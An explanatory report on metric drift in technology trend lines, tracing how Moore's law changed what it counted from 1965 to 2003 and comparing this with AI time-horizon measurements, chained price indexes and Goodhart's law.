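# Metric drift in capability trend lines and how it misleads extrapolation

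## How a trend line can keep its name while its quantity changes

A trend line is drawn through measurements of a quantity at successive dates, and forecasters extrapolate by extending it to predict later measurements. The best-known trend line in technology is Moore's law, which originally meant the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* recounts how people later applied the name to the power of microprocessors, and later still to the computing power that a fixed sum buys.

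Metric drift occurs when a trend line keeps its name while the quantity it plots changes, or while that quantity's relation to what readers want to know changes. A forecast that extends the line then combines changes in capability with changes in the metric.

Researchers now draw similar lines for the abilities of AI models. The evaluator METR plots each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when METR's statistical fit predicts that the model will succeed at it half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this plot helped build support for slowing AI development. They also point out that Moore's law concerns a physical quantity that can be measured directly, while a time horizon is an estimate. It depends on the choice of tasks and on the equation the analyst fits, so drift can arise in more ways.

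### Reading the line

Quantities that grow by multiplication are easiest to read on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same number (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Steady percentage growth, which curves ever more steeply on an ordinary chart, becomes a straight line. The slope of that line is the growth rate, which is easiest to express in doublings per year. One divided by that rate is the doubling time in years.

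In January 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that rate, the longest horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours (5 × 2 × 2) by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) started from this figure and raised her guess to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run rate.

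*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI models) into one scale. It extends the trend on that scale, 0.55 units a year, for three years and gets a gain of about 1.65 units, but warns that this approach leaves out whatever drives the trend.

Logarithmic charts also make errors look small. A millionfold rise is about twenty doublings. On a chart that spans that range, a change of definition that doubled every later count would raise those points by about a twentieth of the chart's height, which most readers would miss.

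### Four kinds of metric drift

Suppose a shopkeeper keeps a chart headed "Visitors", which is the trend's name. The chart plots how many people a door sensor counts walking in. This is the tracked quantity, meaning what the measuring procedure actually counts. The shopkeeper wants to know how many people come to buy, which is the target quantity. Nobody needs to distinguish the two quantities while they rise and fall together, but they can diverge in four ways.

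- The definition changes: the shopkeeper starts to include visits to the shop's website.
- The selection of items changes: the shopkeeper closes the quietest branches, and the average number of visitors per branch rises though no branch is busier.
- The definition holds, but its link to the target breaks: a parcel firm opens a collection point inside the shop, and many of the people whom the sensor counts have come for parcels.
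- An unreported input grows: the shopkeeper spends more on advertising every year, and the chart shows only the visitors.

Changes in definition or selection usually leave a written record, because somebody had to decide on them. A broken link between the measured quantity and the one it stands for may leave no record, because the measurement still works as before. For example, chipmakers could still measure transistor size after the mid-2000s, when shrinking transistors no longer made processors much faster. AI benchmarks can have the same problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on jobs, warns that the relation between benchmark results and performance in real work can shift quickly.

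The link between a metric and the capability it tracks can also vary along the scale, with no event to mark the change. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI models as the time a person needs rises from 2 minutes to 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look equally large on the chart.

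*Position* lists several things besides a model's scale that raise its performance, including better training data, access to tools, and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through many steps). If these inputs go unreported, a reader may credit all of the gain to the model itself. That is a mistake if the target quantity is how fast the underlying models improve, but someone who wants to know what AI products can do should count the tools.

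### Two slopes in one line

Any measure equals the target multiplied by the ratio of measure to target. In the shop, the number of visitors equals the number of buyers times the number of visitors per buyer. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log(measure) = log(target) + log(ratio)

On a logarithmic chart, the slope of the measured line is the sum of the target's slope and the ratio's slope. If the ratio is constant, its slope is zero and the line shows the target's growth correctly, whatever the ratio's value. If the ratio grows, the line is too steep. Anyone who extends the line assumes that both slopes will persist.

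Suppose a shop's visitors double every year, with growth in buyers contributing 0.6 of each doubling and growth in visitors per buyer contributing 0.4. Extending that trend for ten years gives 2^10, or 1,024, times as many visitors. If visitors per buyer stops growing at the start of that period, the doubling time lengthens from 12 months to 20, and after ten years the shop has only 2^6, or 64, times as many visitors. The forecast is then 16 times too high. After one year it was only 1.3 times too high, an error that is easy to mistake for a poor season.

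The second factor might also keep growing. Visitors then reach 1,024 times their old number, as forecast, while buyers reach 64 times theirs. Anyone who read the line as a forecast of buyers is wrong by the same factor of 16. This case is arguably worse for a forecaster than the other, because no point falls off the line to reveal the error.

The formula also covers unreported inputs. If the target is the number of visitors the shop would attract on its original advertising budget, the ratio is the boost from the extra spending. This boost tends to run out sooner than other growth because budgets are limited. Gains from selection also run out once the shopkeeper has closed every branch but the busiest.

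The measured line alone doesn't show how its slope divides into parts. A slope of 1 may be 0.6 plus 0.4, or 1.3 minus 0.3, so someone has to measure one of the parts separately. Gordon Moore did this in 1975 when he divided the growth in components per chip since 1959 into a 20-fold gain from larger chips, a 32-fold gain from finer dimensions and a 100-fold gain from cleverer design. Cleverer design accounted for about two-fifths of the doublings, though Tuomi disputes the component count behind that figure. Moore thought this source of growth was nearly exhausted.

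### Joining two series

Measuring procedures eventually stop being useful, and analysts must then join the old series to a new one. This join, called a splice, requires an overlap set, which is a set of items measured under both procedures. The invented figures below give results for four machines, released a year apart, on an old test and two possible new ones.

| Machine | Old test | New test X | New test Y |
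|---|---|---|---|
| A, year 0 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| B, year 1 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| C, year 2 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| D, year 3 | 80 | 240 | 320 |

Test X gives every machine three times its score on the old test. Dividing the new results by three puts them on the old scale. The doubling time is one year on either test because a constant ratio shifts only the level of the line.

On test Y, scores quadruple every year, so the doubling time is six months. The ratio of new score to old rises from one half for machine A to four for machine D, so no single conversion factor can reconcile the two tests. An analyst who has scores on both tests only for machine D will divide later results by four and attach them to the old series. The joined line will bend sharply upward at machine D, and readers may well mistake the bend for a burst of progress. One shared machine provides a conversion factor but no way to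 check it, so an overlap set needs both old and new machines.

Real splices fall between these cases. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger task set, gave lower horizons for old models and higher ones for recent models, shortening the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Corrections to a statistical method can also change a line's slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

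Errors that affect all items equally distort a growth rate far less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much the trend depends on the people whose working times set the task lengths. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The reanalysis did not test whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, in which case the error would vary along the scale and the slope could change.

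### Baskets that change

Statistical offices have long dealt with this problem. If a consumer price index always prices the same basket of goods, its definition stays fixed but it gradually stops reflecting what households spend, because shoppers change what they buy. When steak becomes expensive they turn to chicken, and new products appear that the old basket lacks. In 1996 the Boskin Commission, reporting to the US Senate, estimated that the official index overstated inflation by 0.15 percentage points a year because shoppers switched between categories of goods and by a further 0.25 because they switched within them, according to *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*. An excess of 0.4 points a year would compound to about 8% in two decades.

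The remedy is to change the basket and chain the old and new series together. The office prices the old basket up to an overlap period, prices the new one from that period on, and multiplies the two results. *Chaining* notes that the method doesn't work without an overlap period. If the old basket's price rose by 20% before the overlap and the new one's rose by 10% after it, the chained index stands at 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 times its starting value.

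The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* shows how much judgment goes into linking a new series to an old one. It advises updating the weights at least every five years. For indexes updated infrequently, it prefers that the two series overlap for a whole year, because seasonal prices can be unusual in a single month. New goods often have no price history, so statisticians must assign them another good's. In a worked example, brisket is given the past prices of stew beef. The guidance also says that users should be told the new series is "not strictly comparable with the old", and that they may not notice the change if the statistical office keeps the old base year.

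Chaining can introduce an error of its own, which statisticians call chain drift. Suppose two goods with equal shares of spending, priced at $1 and $2, swap prices every period. Each time, one price doubles and the other halves, so the plain average of the two changes is (2 + ½) / 2 = 1.25. A chained index built on that average shows 25% inflation every period. After ten periods it stands at more than nine times its starting value, even though both prices are back where they started. A geometric mean avoids the drift in this example, since the square root of 2 × ½ is 1. The US chained index uses a formula of the geometric type, and *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index* estimates its drift at only 0.11 percent for 1999 to 2017.

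A fixed basket keeps tracking one quantity even as that quantity becomes unrepresentative. A chained index stays representative from one period to the next, but over a long stretch there may be no single basket that anyone priced at both the start and the end.

### Noise, changes of pace and Goodhart's law

Noise can move a point off the trend line without any metric drift. It scatters measurements on both sides of the true value and shrinks with more measurement. In early 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap of nearly two years of progress at two doublings a year, so one such estimate can hardly show whether growth has sped up.

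Sometimes the target itself does grow faster. In November 2026 METR concluded that AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to AI research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can check them only in part because the AI developer Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

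An analyst can distinguish a change of pace from drift by running old and new items through the same procedure. A bend caused by a new definition or a new selection of items should then disappear. A bend caused by a broken link between the metric and its target, or by a growing input, would remain. To detect a broken link, the analyst needs a separate measurement of the target. To detect a growing input, the analyst needs a rerun with the input held fixed.

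Goodhart's law is narrower than metric drift. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Keith Hoskin later reworded the law and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Its familiar form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", where "target" means what this report calls the tracked quantity. If the shopkeeper pays the manager a bonus per visitor, the manager may invite passers-by in for free coffee, and the count stops tracking buyers.

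Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, require that optimization cause the collapse, and they describe four ways this happens. First, selecting the highest scores also selects the luckiest. Second, pushing a measure to extremes can take it outside the range where the old relation holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Third, intervening can change the relation itself, as when a large wind farm changes the wind that its planners measured. Fourth, people with other aims, like the manager with the coffee, can exploit the measure. Metric drift can also happen without optimization, which puts it outside Goodhart's law. The wind gauge would fail in the same way if storms simply grew stronger over the decades, and the shoppers who gave up steak were not trying to influence the price index.

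*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. The target's slope falls to zero in the weak form and below zero in the strong form, while the measured line can keep rising through changes in the ratio alone.

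## 1965 to 1979: Moore's law changes what it counts

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of his industry. Integrated circuits, which carry several electronic components on one piece of silicon, still cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and their main user was the military. Moore recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that his message was that integration would make electronics much cheaper, so the quantity he tracked came from a calculation about cost.

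### The cheapest chip per component

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) starts with simple chips, which cost about the same to make however many components they hold, so doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and the maker has to recover the cost of the ruined chips from the ones that work. As the number of components rises, the cost of each therefore falls to a minimum and then climbs.

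This U-shaped curve is the product of two simpler ones, as The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* points out: the cost per component if every chip worked, and a correction for yield, which is the share of chips that do work. In symbols,

cost per component = C / (n × Y(n))

where C is the cost of making one chip, n is the number of components and Y(n) is the yield. Moore gave no formula for the yield, but an invented one shows the shape. Suppose a chip costs $10 to make and Y(n) = e^(−n/50). Each component then costs $1.22 on a working chip of 10 components, $0.54 on one of 50 and $2.73 on one of 200. The minimum lies at exactly 50. If the factory halves its defects, the minimum moves to 100 components and the cost per component there drops by half.

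In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest in circuits with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much.

He then plotted five points. The first was Fairchild's planar transistor of 1959, which he counted as a circuit with one component. The last was a device with about sixty components that Fairchild had in its laboratory and planned to sell soon. The points between them came from the company's Micrologic range. Moore marked the vertical axis in powers of two, and the points lay close to a straight line that rose from 1 (2^0) in 1959 to about 64 (2^6) in 1965, doubling every year. Extending the line by ten years gives 2^16, or 65,536, which is the source of his forecast that the chip with the lowest cost per component would hold 65,000 components in 1975.

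Moore's forecast covered components of every kind. Many early chips had more resistors than transistors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, and transistors became the usual unit only when later designs needed fewer other parts. By Tuomi's account, a 16-kilobit memory chip of the mid-1970s held a little over 16,384 transistors and about as many capacitors. Counting all of this chip's components instead of only its transistors adds one doubling, which is a year of progress at Moore's original pace.

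The 1965 paper already mixed two quantities. Tuomi observes that Moore found the minimum-cost component count from cost curves, then switched to existing chips, which he presented as minimum-cost chips. The curves imply slower growth than the chips do. They put the minimum at about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, a doubling every 15 or 16 months. Ten more years at that rate would give about 11,000 components in 1975, a sixth of Moore's figure. Two rounded numbers give only a rough growth rate, but Moore's own expectation for 1970 also suggests slower growth. Yearly doubling from 64 components in 1965 would give 2,048 by 1970, twice the number he read off his cost curves.

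### The most complex chip

Ten years later Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, revisited his forecast in a talk at an engineering conference. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) reported that the complexity of integrated circuits had roughly doubled every year since their introduction. But its chart showed the component counts of "complex integrated circuits". Moore was now counting components on the most complex chips in existence, instead of on the chip with the lowest cost per component. He did not draw attention to the change, which Tuomi describes as an implicit change in the law's meaning.

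The change also affected the year to which a chip is assigned. A minimum-cost chip belongs to the year when its components are cheapest, while a record-setting chip belongs to the year of its introduction. Tuomi notes that 16-kilobit memory chips were available in 1976, but that the volumes shipped suggest their cost was lowest in 1983. Such a chip has about 33,000 components, nine doublings more than Moore's 64 of 1965. That works out to a doubling every 15 months if the chip is dated to 1976, or every two years if it is dated to 1983. Shipments are only a rough guide to manufacturing cost, so 1983 may be too late. Still, the choice of date alone could account for much of the difference between the law's original pace and its revised one.

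In the same talk, Moore divided the growth since 1959 into contributions from larger chips, finer lines and cleverer design. The area of the most complex chips had increased about 20-fold. Circuit lines had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, a fivefold reduction that fits 25 times (5 × 5) as many components into the same area. Moore fitted a trend to line widths and spacings, extended it over the whole period from 1959, and got a factor of about 32. Larger chips and finer lines together explained a 640-fold increase (20 × 32). Sixteen years of yearly doubling would require about 65,000-fold, which left a factor of about 100 unexplained. He attributed this to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components from each other.

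The factors multiply, so their shares are easiest to compare as doublings.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverness | 100 | 6.6 | 42% |
| All three | 64,000 | 16.0 | 100% |

Some later accounts give cleverness a larger share. IEEE Spectrum puts it at about half, a figure that may come from Moore himself, who recalled in 2006 that cleverness had contributed "nearly half" and that he had rounded this up for simplicity. The rounding lowered the forecast. On the 1975 figures, larger chips and finer lines alone produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. With cleverness rounded up to half, the other two sources account for one doubling every two years. Over a decade, this reduces growth from 57-fold to 32-fold.

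Tuomi's more serious objection is that the chip with 64,000 components did not exist. Moore's last data point was a memory chip of 16,384 bits, which he plotted at roughly 32,000 components, but he then calculated as if it had twice that many. Intel's first 64-kilobit memory chip came out in 1979.

Moore's wording supports this, since he wrote that complexity "should have increased" 65,000-fold under the annual doubling law. He had measured the contributions of area and line width, and he attributed the rest of the predicted increase to cleverness. With 32,000 components instead of 64,000, the factor for cleverness drops from 100 to 50 and its share from 42% to 38%.

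The objection mainly weakens the claim that the 1965 forecast came true. A count of 32,000 is one doubling short, which is a small miss for a ten-year extrapolation from five data points. But the forecast was for the chip with the lowest cost per component, and the 32,000 count measures something different. Intel sold that memory chip for only a few months, and Tuomi thinks it probably wasn't the cheapest per component. The objection doesn't affect the new slope, which depends on area and line width, not on the component count.

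### A forecast that rested on a failed product

The chip behind that last data point was a charge-coupled device, or CCD, which stores data as packets of electric charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. Almost no area is wasted, because the electrodes can be placed as close together as the manufacturing process allows and the array needs no contacts inside it. Moore concluded that tighter packing could bring at most another factor of four, or two doublings. Growth would then depend on larger chips and finer lines, and he expected it to slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

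Moore delayed the predicted slowdown because of what he had seen inside Intel, and later wrote, "I knew too much." A CCD memory was nearly ready for production, with a 64-kilobit version on its way and a 256-kilobit one not far behind. (In 2006 he remembered the first as a 32-kilobit chip, but his 1975 paper gives 16,384 bits.) He expected these products to keep yearly doubling going for a few more years, so he allowed five years for the change.

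CCD memories turned out to be very sensitive to radiation. A single alpha particle from the chip's own packaging could wipe out several bits, and Intel released no more of them after the first. The slope changed at once from doubling every year to doubling every two years. Over five years, yearly doubling would have multiplied the component count by 32, but doubling every two years multiplies it by only 5.7. A forecast that kept the old pace until 1980 would therefore have been too high by a factor of nearly six that year. It would have stayed too high by the same factor afterwards, even if it used the correct slope from then on.

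Moore's two-year figure was correct, but not for the reason he gave. He had expected a successful product to use up the last gains from packing, but the product failed. Anyone who checks only the slope will count the forecast as a success, even though component counts ran well below it.

It is also unclear how much of the bend came from a change in the mix of chips. IEEE Spectrum reports that transistor counts have doubled about every two years for logic chips such as microprocessors since the early 1970s, and about every year and a half for memory chips. By those figures, microprocessors had no slowdown in 1975 to predict. Moore's line in effect joined data from several kinds of chip, starting with logic circuits and ending with a memory device. By the mid-1970s, transistor counts differed greatly between the two. Intel's 8080 microprocessor had 4,500 transistors, about a quarter as many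 as a 16-kilobit memory chip.

### The missing chips of 1965 to 1968

Moore's 1975 chart has points for the early 1960s and a cluster around 1970, but none between 1965 and 1968, although the industry was making chips throughout that period.

The reason, according to Moore (1979) in *Are We Really Ready for VLSI²?*, was that it had been hard to find any product from those years whose complexity came close to the limit at the time. (VLSI stands for very large-scale integration, the next generation of chips.) He blamed two problems with dividing a computer into complex blocks. Each block needed more wires leading out of it than a chip's package could carry, and the blocks tended to be unique, so each sold in tiny quantities. Moore remembered discussions about how to design, make and test several hundred new part types every week, with perhaps 10 to 100 copies of each.

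Calculators and memory chips ended the crisis. An electronic calculator needed only about four chips with 40 connections each, and it sold in large enough numbers to pay for their design. Memory was useful in every computer, and on-chip circuits for selecting storage cells kept the number of wires manageable. Moore thought the industry had got around its problems by finding other markets rather than solving them.

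In the 1979 paper, Moore also made explicit that the line was the "envelope" of complexity growth and that most circuits fell well below it. He compared it with the chips Intel introduced in 1977 and 1978. Few came near the limit he labelled "Moore's Law", and by Tuomi's reading most fell short by a factor of ten, a hundred or even a thousand. The most complex chips were mainly memories.

Plotting a frontier makes sense when the question is what can be done, just as a chart of the world record for the mile shows how fast a human can run. An average over all chips would have been a poor guide to manufacturing ability, because makers went on selling huge numbers of simple chips alongside complex ones. Moore reports that the industry's output of bipolar devices, an older type of chip, rose from about 850 million in 1972 to about 2.5 billion in 1978. So many cheap parts would have pulled the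 average down even while the factories were getting better.

If Moore had plotted the most complex chip on sale each year, his chart would have shown the years in which nobody broke the record. The line would have fallen below the trend after 1965 and then risen steeply to catch up. Instead he left those years blank, and the straight line ran across the gap. This is defensible if the chart is meant to show what factories could have made. But if no chip reached the limit in 1966, the chart's only evidence of where the limit was is the line itself. Buyers had to choose among the chips that existed, so for them those years were a real slowdown.

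The quantity Moore used in 1965, the number of components that gives the lowest cost per component, would not have required a gap, since it exists in every year. By 1979, though, it was becoming a poorer measure of what a chip cost to supply, because the 1965 calculation left out design. That was reasonable when manufacturing made up most of the cost. Moore now estimated that the labour needed to define, design and lay out a complex chip was doubling every two and two-thirds years. With wages rising 10% a year, the cost of that labour doubled every two years, as fast as the component count. Design cost per component therefore stayed the same while manufacturing cost per component kept falling, so the cheapest chip to manufacture was not necessarily the cheapest to bring to market.

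In the 1979 paper, Moore still attributed the change in slope to the loss of packing gains. He presented the difficulty of defining products as a further obstacle to using the complexity that factories could deliver. Tuomi goes a little too far in reading the paper as moving the blame for the slowdown from exhausted cleverness to product definition.

### Noyce's chart and the single law

Most people learned of the law from sources other than Moore's papers. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Fairchild and Intel, published two articles for wider audiences, *Large-scale integration* in *Science* and another in *Microelectronics*, a special issue of Scientific American. He reused Moore's 1975 charts without adding any chips from the two years since. He replaced Moore's caption, "Approximate component count for complex integrated circuits", with the label "circuit complexity versus time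 of introduction".

Dropping the word "complex" removed the only sign that Moore had selected the points. To readers, the data now looked like a record of chips in general, with almost twenty years of unbroken growth. Moore did not explain the gap until two years later, in the proceedings of a technical conference. Other writers widely copied Noyce's charts. Noyce was also the first to use the phrase "Moore's law" in a general publication, though Moore credited the name to Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology.

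Much of the law's reputation for accuracy comes from this history, because readers mistook a succession of different laws for one law with a long run of success. The 1975 version tracked a new quantity and had half the old slope, so it had no record of its own, but readers credited it with the record of the yearly doubling from 1965. Moore announced the slower pace as a forecast, before it showed up in the data, so the revision looked like foresight rather than a correction. He also had information that outsiders lacked, since the last point on his chart in both 1965 and 1975 was an unreleased product of his own company.

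The versions of Moore's law differ enough to ruin a forecast. Over ten years, doubling every year gives 32 times as many components as doubling every two years. The best-known version, a doubling every 18 months, appears in none of Moore's three papers. In 2006 Moore observed that people applied his name to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that approximated a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

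## 1977 to 2003: Moore's law comes to mean computer speed and price

After Noyce's articles, memory chips kept closest to Moore's line. A memory chip repeats one small cell thousands of times, which makes it easy to design and lets it hold more transistors per square millimetre than a microprocessor. Microprocessors would have fallen below the line on the same chart. By the early 1980s, engineers treated the line as a rule about the density of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard type of memory chip.

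Microprocessors returned to the charts as personal computers spread. Some writers charted their transistor counts, and others their speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). These two measures can diverge. Intel's 486 processor doubled in speed in two years, from 20 MIPS in 1989 to 27 in 1990 and 41 in 1991, with no change in the number of transistors.

Tuomi identifies three further extensions of the law in circulation by 2000, all with a period of 18 months. Bill Gates spoke of the processing power of a chip doubling, Al Gore, then US vice president, of computing power doubling, and the economist Robert Gordon of the price of computing power halving. The first version assumes that twice as many components do twice as much work. The second also assumes that software and the rest of the computer improve as fast as the processor, and the third that the gains reach buyers as lower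 prices. Writers could easily make the first assumption without noticing. The introduction to Scientific American's 1997 interview *Gordon E. Moore* says that Moore saw the number of devices on a chip "(and hence the potential power of a computer)" doubling each year.

### Where the 18 months came from

David House, who spent 22 years at Intel, explained the 18-month figure at a public event with Moore in 2005, which Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed. Intel found that a two-year doubling of transistors did little to help sell microprocessors. But that doubling let performance double about every 18 months, so Intel's marketing promoted the 18-month figure instead. People then repeated it as a claim about transistors. Moore agreed and credited House with the change.

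In Moore's account of the reasoning, quoted in The Chip Letter, complexity was doubling every two years and the transistors were also getting faster. Doubling every two years is 0.5 doublings a year, and doubling every 18 months is 0.67, so faster transistors had to contribute only 0.17 doublings a year, or one every six years.

Tuomi doubts that this sum could have produced the figure, because people were already using the figure in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. (A processor's clock sets how many steps the processor takes per second.) But his own data support House's explanation. Desktop computers' clock speeds rose about fourfold in the decade from 1976, or 0.2 doublings a year. Adding 0.5 for transistors gives 0.7, or a doubling every 17 months. The weak part of House's inference is the assumption that doubling the transistors doubles the work done per tick of the clock.

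Microprocessor Report (2004) suggested a rival explanation, that people had split the difference between Moore's 12 months and his 24. Memory chips may also have helped, since each new generation held four times as much as the last and arrived every two to three years. Quadrupling in three years means doubling every 18 months. House's account is the best supported because Moore confirmed it, but the 18-month figure may have spread so widely because it matched more than one trend.

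By the start of the 2000s, even the industry's own documents used the 18-month figure. Tuomi found that Intel's website in April 2002 attributed it to Moore's 1965 paper. The 2001 edition of the industry's technology roadmap, an expert consensus on future chips, defined Moore's law as a doubling of components every 18 months. But its near-term forecasts for microprocessors assumed a doubling every three years. Over a decade, doubling every 18 months gives 102 times as many transistors, while doubling every three years gives 10 times as many.

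### How far the versions diverge

Data on 43 DRAM chips from five generations, which went on sale between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, provide an estimate of how fast memory density actually grew. An exponential curve fitted to their transistors per square millimetre has a growth rate of 31% a year and a doubling time of about 26 months. A similar curve for microprocessor speed in MIPS has a growth rate of 30% a year.

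These percentages look like continuous rates, which compound at every instant. If density rose by 31% once a year, it would take 31 months to double. At a continuous 31% it takes 27 months, close to the stated 26. If the processor speed figure is also continuous, 30% growth comes to 35% over a full year, which is the figure to compare with the 59% a year that an 18-month doubling implies.

| Series | Doubling time | Growth over a year | Ten years | Twenty years |
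|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-month version | 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | 10,300-fold |
| Moore's 1975 version | 24 months | 41% | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Memory density | 26 months | 38% | 25-fold | 600-fold |
| Processor speed, 30% continuous | 28 months | 35% | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| Processor speed, 30% once a year | 32 months | 30% | 14-fold | 190-fold |

A forecast of processor speed that used the 18-month version would have been about five times too high after ten years and 26 times too high after twenty. Anyone who mistakes the continuous growth rate for a yearly one will calculate that the twenty-year forecast was 54 times too high.

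The memory figure is weaker evidence against the 18-month version than it seems, because it measures density and leaves out the growth in chip size. DRAM chips held 16 kilobits in 1976, and makers introduced the first 1-gigabit chips in 1999, which is 16 doublings in 23 years, or one every 17 months. If the end date is instead 2003, when the industry expected the gigabit chip to reach volume production, the doubling time is 20 months. The 18-month version describes the capacity of memory chips fairly well, even though it came from an argument about processor performance.

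### Testing the versions one by one

In 2002 Tuomi argued that no common version of Moore's law fits the record. He tested the versions about component counts mainly on microprocessors. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, by the company's figures at the time. Doubling every 18 months would have brought the count to about 1.5 billion in 2000, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million, a good match after 29 years.

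He objects to the two-year version because growth was irregular. Trend lines through the transistor counts of Intel's processors double every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 386 family arrived, and every 54 months in the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The count then caught up, partly because Intel had begun to put more memory on the processor chip. The Celeron processor of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version with added memory, released a couple of months later, had 19 million. At a two-year doubling, that increase would have taken 32 months. Computers had often carried such memory on separate chips beside the processor, so moving it onto the processor raised the count without adding as much to the computer. The transistor count of a "microprocessor" now included memory that earlier counts had often left out.

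The choice of chip also affects which version of Moore's law fits better. Microprocessor Report started both versions at 50 components in 1965 and extended them to 2004. Doubling every 18 months gives 3.3 billion components, and doubling every two years gives 37 million. Intel's actual chips ranged from 125 million transistors in a Pentium 4 to 592 million in an Itanium 2 that cost $4,226. On a logarithmic scale, the Pentium 4 is much closer to the two-year version. The Itanium 2 is closer to the 18-month version, so an analyst who plots the most complex chip, as Moore did from 1975, would prefer that version.

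For processor speed, Tuomi found that Intel's MIPS ratings rose about tenfold per decade, doubling every three years or slightly more. Over twenty years, this rate gives a 100-fold gain, while the 18-month version of Moore's law gives 10,300-fold. The ratings did not rise for about three and a half years from 1982. But MIPS don't measure how much work each instruction does, so an instruction that handles a thousand bits counts the same as one that handles a single bit.

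The benchmarks that replaced MIPS solved this problem but made long-term comparisons difficult. A group of computer makers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation in 1988 to publish realistic test programs. It revised them in 1992, partly because manufacturers had learned to write compilers (the software that turns programs into machine code) tuned to the tests, and again in 1995 and 2001. According to Tuomi, the people who revised such suites deliberately made them incompatible with earlier versions, so there is no ready-made way to join their results into a long series. The speed version of Moore's law is therefore hard to confirm or refute over several decades.

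In *Moore's Law in Practical Terms*, Atwood makes a shorter comparison on a single benchmark. He looked for the first processor to double the office-software score of a Pentium 4 from August 2001. A chip released 26 months later, in November 2003, came within 2% of doubling it. Atwood prefers to define the law as growth in computing power per unit cost, but his comparison doesn't include prices.

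### What happened to prices

The price version needs a way to compare computers that keep changing. One method follows the price of the same configuration from year to year. Another, hedonic pricing, uses the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or processor speed, and then subtracts the value of improvements from the price. Tuomi collected studies of both kinds. For desktop computers he relied mainly on estimates by Ernst Berndt and colleagues, and he included a competing estimate by Ariel Pakes.

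His halving times are wrong because he assumed that a price falling by 41% a year halves as quickly as a quantity growing by 41% a year doubles. The doubling takes 24 months, but the price is down to 59% of its original level after 12 months and to half after about 16.

| Estimate and period | Fall per year | Published halving time | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues, 1976 to 1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
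| Berndt and colleagues, 1989 to 1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1994 to 1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Pakes, 1995 to 2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

The correction changes part of Tuomi's conclusion. He was right that prices in the 1980s, when the 18-month figure became popular, did not support it. But on the estimates of Berndt and colleagues, the claim that prices halve every 18 months was nearly true in the early 1990s, and prices fell faster than that afterwards. With the same correction, microprocessor prices halved every 19 months between 1985 and 1996. Memory chip prices halved every 18 months in the early 1980s, then about every 39 months until 1996.

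The disagreement between the estimates is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. After five years, a computer that cost $1,000 would cost $71 if prices fell 41% a year and $394 if they fell 17% a year. Some methods even showed prices rising in the late 1990s. The choice of method can therefore determine whether the data support the 18-month version. Prices also respond to competition and gluts, so a fall in price may not reflect a technical gain.
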